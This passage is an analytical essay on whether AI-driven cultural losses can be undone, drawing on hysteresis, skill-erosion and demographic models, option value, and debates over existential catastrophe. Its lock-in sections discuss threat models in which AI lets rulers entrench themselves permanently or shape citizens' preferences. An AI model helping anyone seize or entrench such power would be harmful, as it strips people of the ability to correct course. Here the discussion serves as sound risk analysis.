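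Mill argues that people learn to manage shared business by serving on juries, running local affairs and organising charities, and that a free constitution can't last without the habits they form this way. These habits are part of a culture, like songs or recipes, but losing them also damages people's capacity to revise the rest of the culture.

People can keep the capacity to revise their culture without keeping the particular language, records or habits they have now. The villagers need a common language to argue about their weddings, but it can be different from the one their great-grandparents spoke, and a neighbouring valley's songs might be as good an alternative as their own old ones. Restoring an earlier state is more demanding, because it requires records of that particular state.

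The danger is greatest when people lose one of these before they have a replacement. If the grandparents speak only the old language and the children only a new one, they can't explain to each other what they want. An AI could easily translate for them, but the family's ability to agree on anything would then depend on the AI translating faithfully.

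## How a change that could be undone becomes permanent

A village may keep its AI music long after the reason for adopting it has gone. Suppose we score AI music's advantage over live singers, in money and effort, from 0 to 100. The villagers switch to AI music when the score rises above 60. To go back, they would have to find singers, rehearse and persuade their relatives, so they return to live singers only when the score falls below 20. Between 20 and 60, they keep whichever kind of music they already have.

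| Year | AI's cost advantage | Music at weddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Singers |
| 2 | 65 | AI |
| 3 | 50 | AI |
| 4 | 19 | Singers |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the advantage is 50 in both the first year and the third, but the music is different. This is *hysteresis*, where a change stays in place after its cause has gone because reversing it takes more than making it did.

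A subsidy for singers worth 5 points would have prevented the switch in year 2. Reversing it in year 3 takes just over 30 points, about six times as much, but a village that can pay this will get its singers back. The same subsidy would still work thirty years later if the lower threshold had not moved. If the threshold had dropped below zero, singers would have to be cheaper than AI before anyone went back to them.

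### How lost skill affects the way back

Loss of skill is one thing that separates the two thresholds. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population whose members work either unaided or with AI. A person working unaided gets a return equal to their own skill, a number between 0 and 1, while everyone working with AI gets the same return, *b*. Practice raises skill towards 1, and relying on AI lets it fall towards 0. Now and then each person looks at someone else, and is more likely to copy that person's way of working if that person is getting a higher return.

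A population of experts takes up AI only if *b*, what AI earns its users, is above 1, the amount an expert earns without it. Going back is harder because the first person to quit AI has almost no skill left, earns little and so gives others no reason to follow. Practice slowly restores the skill, but the person may lose patience and return to AI first. The population returns to unaided work only if each person who quits wins over more than one AI user, on average, before going back to AI. With Lambiotte's usual settings, this requires *b* to fall below about 0.32. Suppose an AI service earned its users 1.1 for long enough, perhaps because the company was selling it cheaply, and then settled at 0.6. Everyone could go on relying on it even though they used to earn 1 without it.

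The return threshold depends on how quickly people relearn, not on how quickly they forget. If they relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises to about 0.49, which makes going back easier. A good singing teacher might therefore help the village more than any effort to slow forgetting, although fast forgetting makes a half-converted population more likely to convert completely. Lambiotte did not fit the model to data. The model also assumes that AI benefits novices and experts equally, which fits a song generator better than a tool that rewards expertise.

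In this model practice alone rebuilds skill, even from nothing. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume instead that people need some skill in order to gain more. If the AI disappears, skill *s* grows at the rate

*g* × (*s* + 0.01) × (1 − *s*)

where *g* is the speed of learning and the 0.01 stands for what education or training can still teach people who have lost the skill entirely. If that number were 0, a population with no skill would stay at zero for ever, and the loss would be permanent.

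Park and colleagues put the recovery time from zero at roughly 100/*g*, far longer than institutions plan for. That looks like an overestimate, because it assumes learning stays at its slow initial pace, while in their own equation it speeds up as skill returns. With the AI gone, people would get from no skill to half of full skill in about 4.6/*g*, around four times as long as if they started from a quarter of full skill. While the AI is available and better than they are, people in the model delegate to it and never start relearning. What Park and colleagues call "irreversible dependency" is thus a slow recovery, though only a very small number in the equation, which in the village might represent a single tape, separates it from a permanent loss.

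### The recovery rate

A threshold shows how hard it is to go back at one moment, while permanence concerns every later moment as well. Let *r*₁ be the chance that the village regains its songs in the first decade after losing them, *r*₂ the chance that it does so in the second decade if it has not already, and so on. These are its *recovery rates*. The chance that it never regains the songs is

(1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × (1 − *r*₃) × …

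If the chance of recovery stays at 10% per decade, the village has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting the songs back within a century, and that chance approaches 100% as more time passes.

Now suppose the rate starts at 10% but halves every decade, as old singers die and fewer people remember that there was anything to regain. The product 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … settles at about 0.81 instead of zero. The village therefore has an 81% chance of never recovering its songs, though nobody could have told the two cases apart during the first decade.

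| Recovery rate per decade | Recovered within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 65% | Over 99% | Certain |
| Always 1% | 10% | 63% | Certain |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10% divided by the number of the decade) | 26% | 41% | Certain |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … (halving) | 19% | 19% | 19% |

These rates are also only illustrations, since nobody has measured one for a real culture. But they show that permanence depends more on whether the recovery rate keeps falling than on how hard recovery is today. A village with a steady 1% chance of recovery starts with much worse prospects than one whose chance begins at 10% and keeps halving. The first village is still less likely to have recovered after two centuries, but it becomes the more likely one soon afterwards.

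In the third row, the rate falls forever but recovery is still certain. This is because the rates in that row (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on) eventually add up to more than any number you choose, whereas the halving rates add up to only 20%. The village in the third row would wait over 5,000 years for an even chance of recovery, but its loss is not permanent.

Recovery would also be certain eventually if its chance per decade stopped halving at some minimum, such as one in a thousand, provided there were still people around to do it. Calling a loss permanent therefore means predicting that nothing will ever stop the chance from falling or raise it again. That is a strong prediction to make about a village that might find an old tape or get an AI tutor.

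### Too few learners

One thing that might push the rate down is a shortage of people learning a craft. In the model of Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, *N* people in each generation try to copy the craft's best practitioner. Most end up worse than their teacher. A few do better, through luck or a useful mistake, and the best of them becomes the model for the next generation. Average skill then changes in each generation by

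−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *α* measures how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, *β* measures how much learners differ from one another, and ln is the natural logarithm. More learners means a better best learner. Setting the change to zero gives the number needed to keep the craft at its present level:

*N** = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

The threshold is about 616 learners for a fairly easy craft (*α* = 7, *β* = 1) and about 4,550 for a harder one (*α* = 9). Simulations in *Chapter 13 Demography*, from a textbook on cultural evolution, gave similar thresholds, 639 and 4,806. A community with 1,000 learners would slowly get better at the easy craft and worse at the hard one.

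*N* is the number of people who learn from a shared pool of practitioners, not the total population. A country of fifty million could therefore fall below the threshold for wedding singing if AI left hardly anyone with a reason to learn it.

This doesn't make the loss permanent, because the change in each generation depends on the number of learners, not on how much skill has already been lost. With 1,000 learners, the harder craft would lose about 15 units of skill in ten generations, and with 10,000 learners it would regain them in about nineteen. The recovery rate would keep falling only if something else also happened, such as worse singing attracting fewer learners, who then sang even worse. This is plausible, but Henrich's formula doesn't include it.

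AI could move the threshold in either direction. The textbook chapter suggests that teaching could reduce both *α* and *β*, and an AI tutor might do the same, but the threshold depends on their ratio. Suppose a tutor cut *α* from 9 to 6 but made its pupils so alike that *β* fell from 1 to 0.6. The craft would then need about 12,000 learners instead of 4,550, because fewer pupils would stumble on anything better than what they were taught.

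### Tasmania and the critics

Henrich built the model to explain a puzzle about Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. From an estimated population of 4,000, Henrich reckons that 800 to 1,000 people were potential learners of any one craft. Bone tools became rarer over thousands of years and disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

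Fish bones vanish from the archaeological record at around the same time, and fishing did not return in the nearly four thousand years that followed. Tasmanians refused the fish that Europeans offered them and were disgusted at the thought of eating it. If their ancestors had fished, they had lost the wish to do so as well as the skill. (One archaeologist thinks the bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case they may never have fished at all.)

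Other researchers had suggested that Tasmanians gave up these things because they were not worth the trouble in that climate. Henrich replies that foragers in Tierra del Fuego, where it is colder, used nets, barbed spears, bows and sewn clothing. These foragers were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the example. They say that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make. Tasmanians who no longer made them still wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and passed on many songs, dances and stories, all of which were harder to learn. In many small societies children learn mainly from their parents, and population size would have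 no such effect if everyone copied a parent or the most common method. Of eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation for a culture's complexity, six found that population size had no effect.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that learning mostly from parents slows the decline but does not change the threshold, as long as people sometimes copy someone more skilled. They also object that several of the negative studies counted only the members of individual groups, even though those groups were in close contact with their neighbours and the theory concerns everyone who shares the knowledge. They put off a detailed reply on Tasmania, saying that "little hinges on this single example". That is reasonable for the general theory, but it leaves the best-known case of the loss in doubt.

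The remaining evidence is just as mixed. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found that the model's losses largely remain if skills follow a normal distribution, but that they require a larger fall in population. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population matters much less under a different definition of complexity. By contrast, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had richer and more complex toolkits. Mark Collard also co-wrote the 2016 critique. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which paper planes improved over the generations when people could study one earlier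 plane, but not when they could study two or four, possibly because they had too much to remember.

So the formula does not reliably predict what happens when a craft goes from 5,000 learners to 1,000. The dispute matters less if AI leaves a craft with only a few learners, because almost any account of learning predicts trouble then.

### Lock-in

People who write about the far future usually discuss permanence as *lock-in*. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, defines a feature of society as locked in at a particular time if an extremely well-informed observer would find its long-run outcome notably uncertain before then, but would give far fewer outcomes any real chance afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Another is *global value lock-in*, after which every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller set than before and is very unlikely to adopt any others.

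This can happen gradually, as it does in the village whose recovery rate halves. When the songs disappear, the chance that they will never return is 81%. If they are still missing after one decade, it is 90%, after two it is 95%, and after three about 98%. Nothing in particular happens in any of those decades. Finnveden and his co-authors likewise expect that values could become very stable without anyone locking them in at a particular moment.

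A locked-in society can still change a great deal. It might alternate between booms and slumps forever, with only the cycle fixed. Lock-in also doesn't have to be permanent, since the definition of global value lock-in includes cases that end after millions of years. It isn't always bad either, and many people would be glad to lock in basic human rights.

The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in differently, as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this definition because it requires saying who could change what, which is often unclear, for instance when somebody has built an AI to dislike a certain change. They define lock-in only by what is likely. They admit that this groups a rash decision to freeze today's values with a thoughtful society that has considered the alternatives, remains open to them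 and will probably stay as it is.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that the term "locked in" misses some of the most important cases because it suggests that nobody can get out. In these cases, powerful people could change a society but choose to keep shaping it in the same way indefinitely.

Suppose the village council could bring back live singing with a single vote. It has ample money, the archive and a teacher ready to start. But its members grew up with AI music and like it, and they choose successors who like it too. The songs may therefore never return, even though the council could reverse the change at any time.

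The recovery rate does not distinguish this village from one that is desperate for its songs and has no means of getting them back. In each decade,

recovery rate = chance that people try × chance that the attempt succeeds

A village with a 50% chance of trying to revive its songs, and a 2% chance of succeeding if it tries, has a 1% chance of recovering them. So does a village that has a 1% chance of trying but is sure to succeed if it does. A good teacher could greatly improve the first village's chances but wouldn't help the second, which needs someone to make people want the songs.

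People may also be unwilling to reverse a change for different reasons. The council may have listened to both kinds of music and prefer AI's, in which case it is making a choice. Or something may prevent its members from ever wanting anything else. Forethought's essay describes rulers who use advanced AI to design citizens who approve of them, so the rulers don't need to spy on anyone. It also describes people who can edit their own preferences and who choose one that protects itself, such as the wish to obey a religious teacher and to keep having that wish. Such people would be physically able to change course but would never do it, so the change would be as permanent as one they were unable to undo.

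Those technologies do not exist, but ordinary upbringing has a weaker version of the same effect. If Tasmanians' ancestors had fished, their descendants would have turned down an offer to teach them to fish by the time Europeans arrived.

### Rulers and competition

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that MacAskill conflates two ways in which values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and forbid any departure from them. Or nobody might be in charge, and competition might keep favouring the same values until they were the most common.

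Under a ruler who refuses to change the culture, most people can only wait for the ruler to relent, fall out with the army or lose a war. Under competition, anyone can behave differently, but doing so puts them at a disadvantage. A music service that went back to paying human songwriters would have higher costs than its rivals and might go out of business, so every company in the industry could prefer human songwriters and still not hire them. The way out is an agreement that everyone keeps, like the one that banned CFCs. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit et al. describe it, is closer to the competitive case, because it doesn't require anyone to seize power.

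Preventing one kind of lock-in can cause another. MacAskill would like a long period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible, with limits on competition so that the most aggressive ideologies do not win in the meantime. He calls this the "lock-in paradox" because people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, takes the danger more seriously than MacAskill does. A central power strong enough to restrain competition between nations would also be strong enough to make its own values permanent, and Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster that way than through competition alone.

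### Whether anything social lasts

History gives good reason to doubt that any social arrangement is permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. *AGI and Lock-in* sorts the causes of such collapses into foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and internal rebellion. Each of these has helped keep the recovery rate above some minimum, so that people have had some chance of getting out of a bad arrangement.

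Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove all four causes of a regime's fall. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI officials would not grow old or desert, and a society that had already invented everything would not be surprised by new inventions. It is hard to say how much each cause has mattered. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks the death of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but also an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if people did not age. To last forever, a regime would have to remove every cause, because any one of them could eventually bring it down.

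A change need not become permanent all at once. Forethought's essay describes rulers who are secure for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then use the twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Their rule becomes permanent only if the risk of losing power in each period also keeps shrinking fast enough. If the periods kept doubling but the risk stayed at 10% per period, the rulers would more likely than not have fallen by the end of the seventh, about 1,270 years in. They would have roughly a one in eight chance of lasting through twenty periods, which is more than ten million years.

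The essay answers the objection that history has always been in flux by comparing it to a roulette ball, whose path is unpredictable but which always ends up in a slot. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly argues that a society with a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year will eventually enter one. Both arguments assume that there is a state societies do not leave. If a society has a 1% chance per decade of entering a state and a 10% chance per decade of leaving it, it will spend about an eleventh of its time there on average and never stay there permanently. The case for permanence therefore has to rest on the technology that would keep a society in such a state.

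Hanson doubts that AI would make values permanent. Companies, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change all the time. Software does not age either, but it still goes wrong over the years. Values can also drift even when copying is perfect. An institution determined to prevent this drift could ban the kinds of thinking that lead to it and, in the extreme, halt all philosophy and technical progress. Finnveden and his co-authors are most confident about stability on Earth because a civilisation could achieve it by stagnating completely.

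All these doubts concern things that people have to maintain, such as a regime or an official set of values. Some losses, however, last without anyone's effort. The village's unrecorded lullabies, for example, would stay lost even after a revolution.

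## Whether permanent loss is worse in kind than long loss

The village's unrecorded lullabies are gone for good, while the wedding songs in its archive might only go unsung for three hundred years. Much of the writing about catastrophes treats permanent loss as different in kind from long loss. In one model from environmental economics, however, a change that people can never undo is worth the same as one that is merely too expensive to undo.

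### What it costs to be unable to go back

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) shows that developing wild land can be a mistake today even if the expected benefits exceed the costs. The land's future value is uncertain, and people who wait can decide with better information. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

Suppose the village is thinking of replacing its wedding singers with AI music. The change would bring a benefit of 10 now, in saved money and effort. Its later effect is equally likely to be worth 40 or −30, depending on something nobody knows yet, such as whether guests will still enjoy themselves once the novelty has worn off. The villagers will find out which before they next have to decide. Keeping the singers is worth 0 throughout.

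| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt AI music, with no way back | 10 + ½ × 40 + ½ × (−30) | 15 |
| Wait, then adopt it only if it is good | 0 + ½ × 40 + ½ × 0 | 20 |
| Adopt it now, and drop it for free if it is bad | 10 + ½ × 40 + ½ × 0 | 30 |

If the villagers thought they had to choose now between AI music forever and singers forever, they would compare 15 with 0 and adopt the music. But if adoption is irreversible, they do better to wait, because they give up the immediate 10 but avoid a loss of 30 half the time, which is worth 15 on average.

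Most changes can be reversed, but at a cost. If going back costs *c*, perhaps in fees for singing teachers, the villagers pay it only when the music turns out badly, so adoption is worth 30 − *c*/2. At a cost of 10, adoption is worth 25, which is better than waiting. At 20, adopting and waiting are worth the same, and above that the villagers should wait. Above 30, they would rather keep the bad music than pay to reverse the change, so adoption is worth 15 however high the cost goes.

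So in this model irreversibility is a matter of degree, and nothing special happens when going back becomes impossible. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* similarly uses a single number for how reversible an investment is. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest cleared for farming. Another forest may later grow there and look much like the first, but its ecology will differ.

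Economists have measured option value, the worth of keeping a choice open, in two ways. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the measure used in environmental economics was equivalent to the one Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck had developed for business investment. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that they differ, as they do in the village example. The environmental measure is the value of learning how good the music is, given that the villagers have already decided to wait. It is 15, because learning raises the value of waiting from 5 to 20. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the value of being free to wait. It is only 5, because waiting is worth 20 and the villagers could have had 15 by adopting the music at once.

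Few researchers have estimated how large option value is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents valued a year's chance to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Waiting can also do lasting damage. A government that delays cutting emissions until the science is clearer keeps its money, but the climate continues to warm.

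### When nobody is left to choose

The figure of 20 for waiting holds only if someone learns how good the music is and can act on it. As Fisher points out, postponing a decision gains nothing without new information, and the information is useful only to people who are still free to choose. The table shows what happens if the villagers can't learn how good the music is, or can't act on what they learn.

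| | Wait | Adopt, with free reversal |
|---|---|---|
| The villagers can learn and act | 20 | 30 |
| They can act but never learn which outcome holds | 5 | 15 |
| They can learn but never act | 0 | 15 |

In the middle row, the villagers can still adopt the music later, but they must do so without knowing what it will be worth, and its later value averages 5. In the bottom row, those who waited must keep what they had. Those who adopted the music keep it in both rows, either because it still looks better than nothing on average or because they can't get rid of it. They get 15, the same as if adoption had been irreversible from the start, although the music hasn't changed and dropping it would still be free.

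This reverses the model's result. Waiting was better than irreversible adoption (20 against 15), but villagers who can't learn or can't act do better by adopting at once. Waiting is worthwhile only if people will later be able to use the choice it keeps open.

Losing the capacity to revise does more damage than making one decision hard to reverse, because it affects every decision. Suppose the village faces ten separate decisions like this one, on matters such as music, schooling and festivals. If all ten are freely reversible, they are worth 300 together. If one becomes irreversible, the villagers can wait on that one, and the total falls to 290. If they lose the ability to learn or to act, it falls to 150. This loss removes the value of every open option at once, including options the villagers haven't thought of yet and so can't add to the total.

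The loss is still finite. A gift worth 200 would more than make up for it, and someone who thinks no gift could be large enough needs a reason from outside the model. The value of adoption also falls smoothly as reversal becomes less likely. If there is a chance *q* that the villagers will both notice a bad outcome and manage to reverse it without further loss, adoption is worth 15 + 15*q*. That is 22.5 when *q* is a half, 15.15 when it is 1%, and 15 when it is zero. Losing the last 1% of the capacity therefore lowers the value by only 0.15, compared with 14.85 for losing the rest.

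However, the model assumes that the villagers' standard for judging music stays fixed. They discover whether AI music is worth 40 or −30, but living with it doesn't change how they judge it. Suppose instead that anyone who lives with AI music for twenty years comes to rate it at 40, even if they would have rated it at −30 by today's standard. Adopting it is then worth 15 by today's standard but 50 by the later one, and nobody will ever want to go back. The calculation doesn't show which figure to use.

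In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people may be badly confused about what is ultimately worth wanting, so there is great option value in preserving, and if possible improving, their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. He wants future people to have better judgement, better technology and more power to coordinate, without their values being corrupted along the way. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they could still choose one that only looked best at the time.

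This gives the capacity to revise a different role from everything else in the calculation, because people use it to correct the scale as well as to choose the option that scores highest. That is a good reason to expect any value assigned to the capacity to be unreliable. It does not show that losing the capacity is infinitely bad, or distinguish permanent losses from long ones. A village that can't correct its standards for three hundred years has lost a capacity with the same special role, but for a limited time.

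### Option value where people need it most

Relying on future people to put things right has a further difficulty. In *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, Rozendal (2019) replies to Bostrom that future people can use an option only if they are both able and motivated to change course. Societies whose members are wise, powerful and well coordinated would probably be doing well already, and the worst futures are likely to be those in which people can't change course or don't want to. Rozendal is writing about human extinction, and concludes that letting later generations decide humanity's future is only a weak reason to prevent it.

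The forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* collects similar arguments by several writers. One commenter adds that keeping options open is most attractive when you will be the one choosing. Humanity as a whole may choose very differently from any one person, and some people's considered values horrify others. For the village, it matters whether the choice to bring back the singers belongs to the families who miss them or to a council that never liked them.

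Rozendal's argument is weaker for culture than for extinction. Capable and well-meaning people often make mistakes that they later correct. For example, governments banned CFCs after their own societies had used them widely in refrigerators. Cultures are also seldom wise or helpless in every area, so a village might be able to reform its schools but not its music. There is plenty of option value between the best and worst cases. But the argument does show that leaving a decision to later generations is not enough if the cultural change itself may leave them unable or unwilling to make it.

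### Permanence and humanity's potential

People who study existential risk give permanence a special place. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, uses almost the same words. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes losing this potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. These could be a world without people, one where civilisation has collapsed and can't recover, or one where it survives in a terrible form that nobody can escape.

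On these definitions, a disaster from which humanity recovers is in a different category from one it never overcomes, even if both look the same for the first thousand years. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because killing everyone would end a history that could continue for a billion years.

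Bostrom estimates that about 10¹⁶ future lives would be lost, assuming that a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years and that each lives about a century. By comparison, he calls a delay of several million years before a civilisation makes good use of its resources "brief".

Sienicki and Sienicki say that a recovered civilisation need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies, as long as people have what they need for a viable future. A village that forgot all its songs would therefore have lost none of its potential if it could still make and choose new ones. On these definitions, permanence could make a loss different in kind only if people lost that potential, so losing the songs for ever would not qualify.

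Parfit argues that a war that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills 99% of people, but most of that difference comes from the number of lives and years lost. The 1% who survive the second war could eventually have far more descendants than the number of people it killed. Someone could accept all of this and still think that a permanent loss is simply the longest, and therefore the largest, loss.

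### Where the line would fall

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that "potential" can't provide a sharp line. Suppose it meant the best future that is still possible. If a totalitarian government took over the world with technology that would probably keep it in power until humans died out, but people had a 1% chance of overthrowing it, the best possible future would be as good as before. Humanity would then have lost no potential, yet the takeover would clearly be a catastrophe of the kind the definitions are meant to cover. Hardly anything becomes strictly impossible, since a freak quantum event could in theory reassemble an extinct humanity.

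Greaves concludes that, on the most useful reading, losing potential means losing *expected value*, the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their likelihood. An event is then an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* discusses how large that fraction must be. Greaves suggests that either 90% or 50% would be a reasonable threshold, because the concept itself is vague.

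If life under the dictatorship were worth no more than extinction, and any escape came early, a 1% chance of escape would mean a loss of 99%. A 20% chance would mean a loss of 80%, which is a catastrophe by one threshold but not by the other. Either way, the last 1% matters about as little as it did in the village. If people did escape against the odds, Greaves would allow us to call the takeover an existential catastrophe and the escape an existential "eucatastrophe", an event as good as the first was bad. That description is natural, but it implies that people can recover from an existential catastrophe.

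Another of Greaves's examples involves no lasting change. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in this century, tortures them all their lives and then dies. By 2200 everything has returned to normal. With enough victims, this would destroy as much expected value as human extinction. Greaves says people may still want to add permanence to the definition, because the realistic dangers all involve lasting losses. On this view, permanence helps focus attention on the likely cases but is not what makes them so bad.

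People living through a loss may also be unable to tell whether it is permanent or only long. In a third example, a dictatorship has made itself impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else reasonably keeps hoping for a recovery that can't happen. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happens at the takeover, and that any later discovery of the truth is only evidence of it. Similarly, a village that learns its last tape was blank had already lost its songs.

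Every human future is also finite. Even if people survive everything else, the universe will eventually run out of usable energy, and Bostrom counts such an end as a success if humanity has by then achieved much of what it could. "Permanent" can therefore only mean "for as long as people would otherwise have lasted", so whether a loss is permanent depends on how long that would have been. The table shows the average share of the future that passes before people regain what they lost, for several constant recovery rates.

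| Recovery rate per decade | Future of 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | Endless future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 10% | 0.1% | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 95% | 63% | 1% | Practically none |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 95% | 10% | Practically none |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Over 1,000 years, a recovery rate of 0.01% is almost the same as no recovery at all. Over a million years the difference is large, but it would be small again if the rate were low enough. In an endless future, any steady chance of recovery, however small, reduces the loss from everything to a negligible share. So the intuition that permanent loss is different in kind from very long loss is correct only if the future is endless, which physics probably rules out.

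### People who live before the recovery

Suppose people lose their influence over culture for a thousand years and then regain it. If eight billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years, 100 million are born every year, so about 92 billion would be born after the loss and die before the recovery. If the loss harms them, the recovery comes too late to help them, and for them the loss might as well be permanent. The loss would be irreversible for all of them by Pols and Romijn's lifetime test.

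Someone who adds up the value of all lives will reply that these people already count. On this view, a billion bad years are a million times worse than a thousand, but a permanent loss is worse only because it contains more of the same harm. Someone who compares individual complaints without adding them together has even less reason to see a difference in kind. A woman who lives and dies in the second century of the loss has the same complaint whether the loss ends eight centuries later or never.

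A better argument for a difference in kind concerns projects that people share across generations. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who values the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes science, the search for a better society and the development of particular artistic and cultural traditions. People can resume an interrupted project, but one that ends for good stays unfinished. A musician who copies out old songs during a thousand-year loss is contributing to the recovery, though she will never see it. If the recovery never comes, her work will not reach anyone who can use it, however good her reasons.

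This does identify something that a permanent loss destroys and a long one may leave intact. But Adams also thinks continuity is an essential part of the project's value, and continuity weakens as an interruption gets longer. After three hundred years, people who regained control of their culture could plausibly see themselves as continuing what their ancestors had begun. After a million years, they might know nothing about those ancestors and share no tradition with them. They would have a future but would be starting a new project. By Adams's own standard, then, a long enough loss can end the old project even if people eventually recover.

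The weight people give to permanence can change what they decide to do. A government might have money for only one of two programmes. The first would reduce the chance that people permanently lose their influence over culture from 2% to 1%. The second would shorten a certain loss of influence from 300 years to 30. If humanity would otherwise last a billion years, the first programme saves an average of 10 million years of human influence, and the second saves 270. Anyone who counts all years equally will strongly prefer the first, even if the 1% estimate is little better than a guess.

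Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the usual definition of existential risk, based on the loss of vast amounts of value, depends on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. Adams's view shows that someone can reject those assumptions and still care about permanence. But the objection does count against the calculation for the two programmes, which values a year in the very distant future the same as a year that people now alive will live through. Some of today's children would live to see the recovery from the second programme, but all of them would have died more than two centuries before the recovery from the first.

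## What experiments show about undoing AI's effects on culture

Nobody has yet observed a society trying to undo AI's effects on its culture. Researchers have studied students, doctors, programmers and authors after they lost an AI tool or rejected habits associated with it, over periods from fifteen minutes to a few years. Some studies measure a cultural state, such as the variety of a group's ideas. Others measure skill and patience, which people need to revise anything.

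### Ideas after ChatGPT

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran one of the oldest of these experiments, and the one closest to culture, in *When ChatGPT is gone*. They gave 61 university students two creative tasks a day for a week. The students had three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick, and then as long as they liked to propose new functions for a product such as VR glasses. Everyone worked unaided on the first day. For the next five days, 31 of them had ChatGPT and the other 30 did not. On day seven everyone worked unaided again, and on day 30 they listed uses for a sponge.

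With ChatGPT, the students' ideas were more original and more useful, according to raters who did not know which group they were reading. Most of the advantage went when ChatGPT did. On day six the ChatGPT group scored 39.8 for novelty against 14.8 for the others, and on day seven 17.6 against 13.0, a difference that could be chance. (The paper reports no difference on day 30 either, though one of its own tables gives the former ChatGPT users a small lead in novelty.)

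The researchers also measured how alike the answers within each group were in meaning, with 1 standing for identical. These are the figures for the everyday objects:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never had ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Had ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
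| Gap | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Most of the gap in homogeneity between the ChatGPT and control groups disappeared within a day, although the paper's full title says that "homogeneity persists". The gap averaged 0.13 while the students had ChatGPT. About a quarter of that remained on day seven and a little under half on day 30. A steadily fading effect would not grow between those days, so the choice of object probably matters, and the control group's figure varied between 0.30 and 0.48 from one object to the next. A second measure, of how widely each group's answers were spread, shows no narrowing on day seven and a clear narrowing on day 30. Each group had about thirty people, so a few of them could produce either pattern.

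So the variety of the students' ideas, a small part of culture, largely came back by itself. The experiment did not measure whether the students had noticed that their ideas had become similar, or whether they would have wanted to do anything about it.

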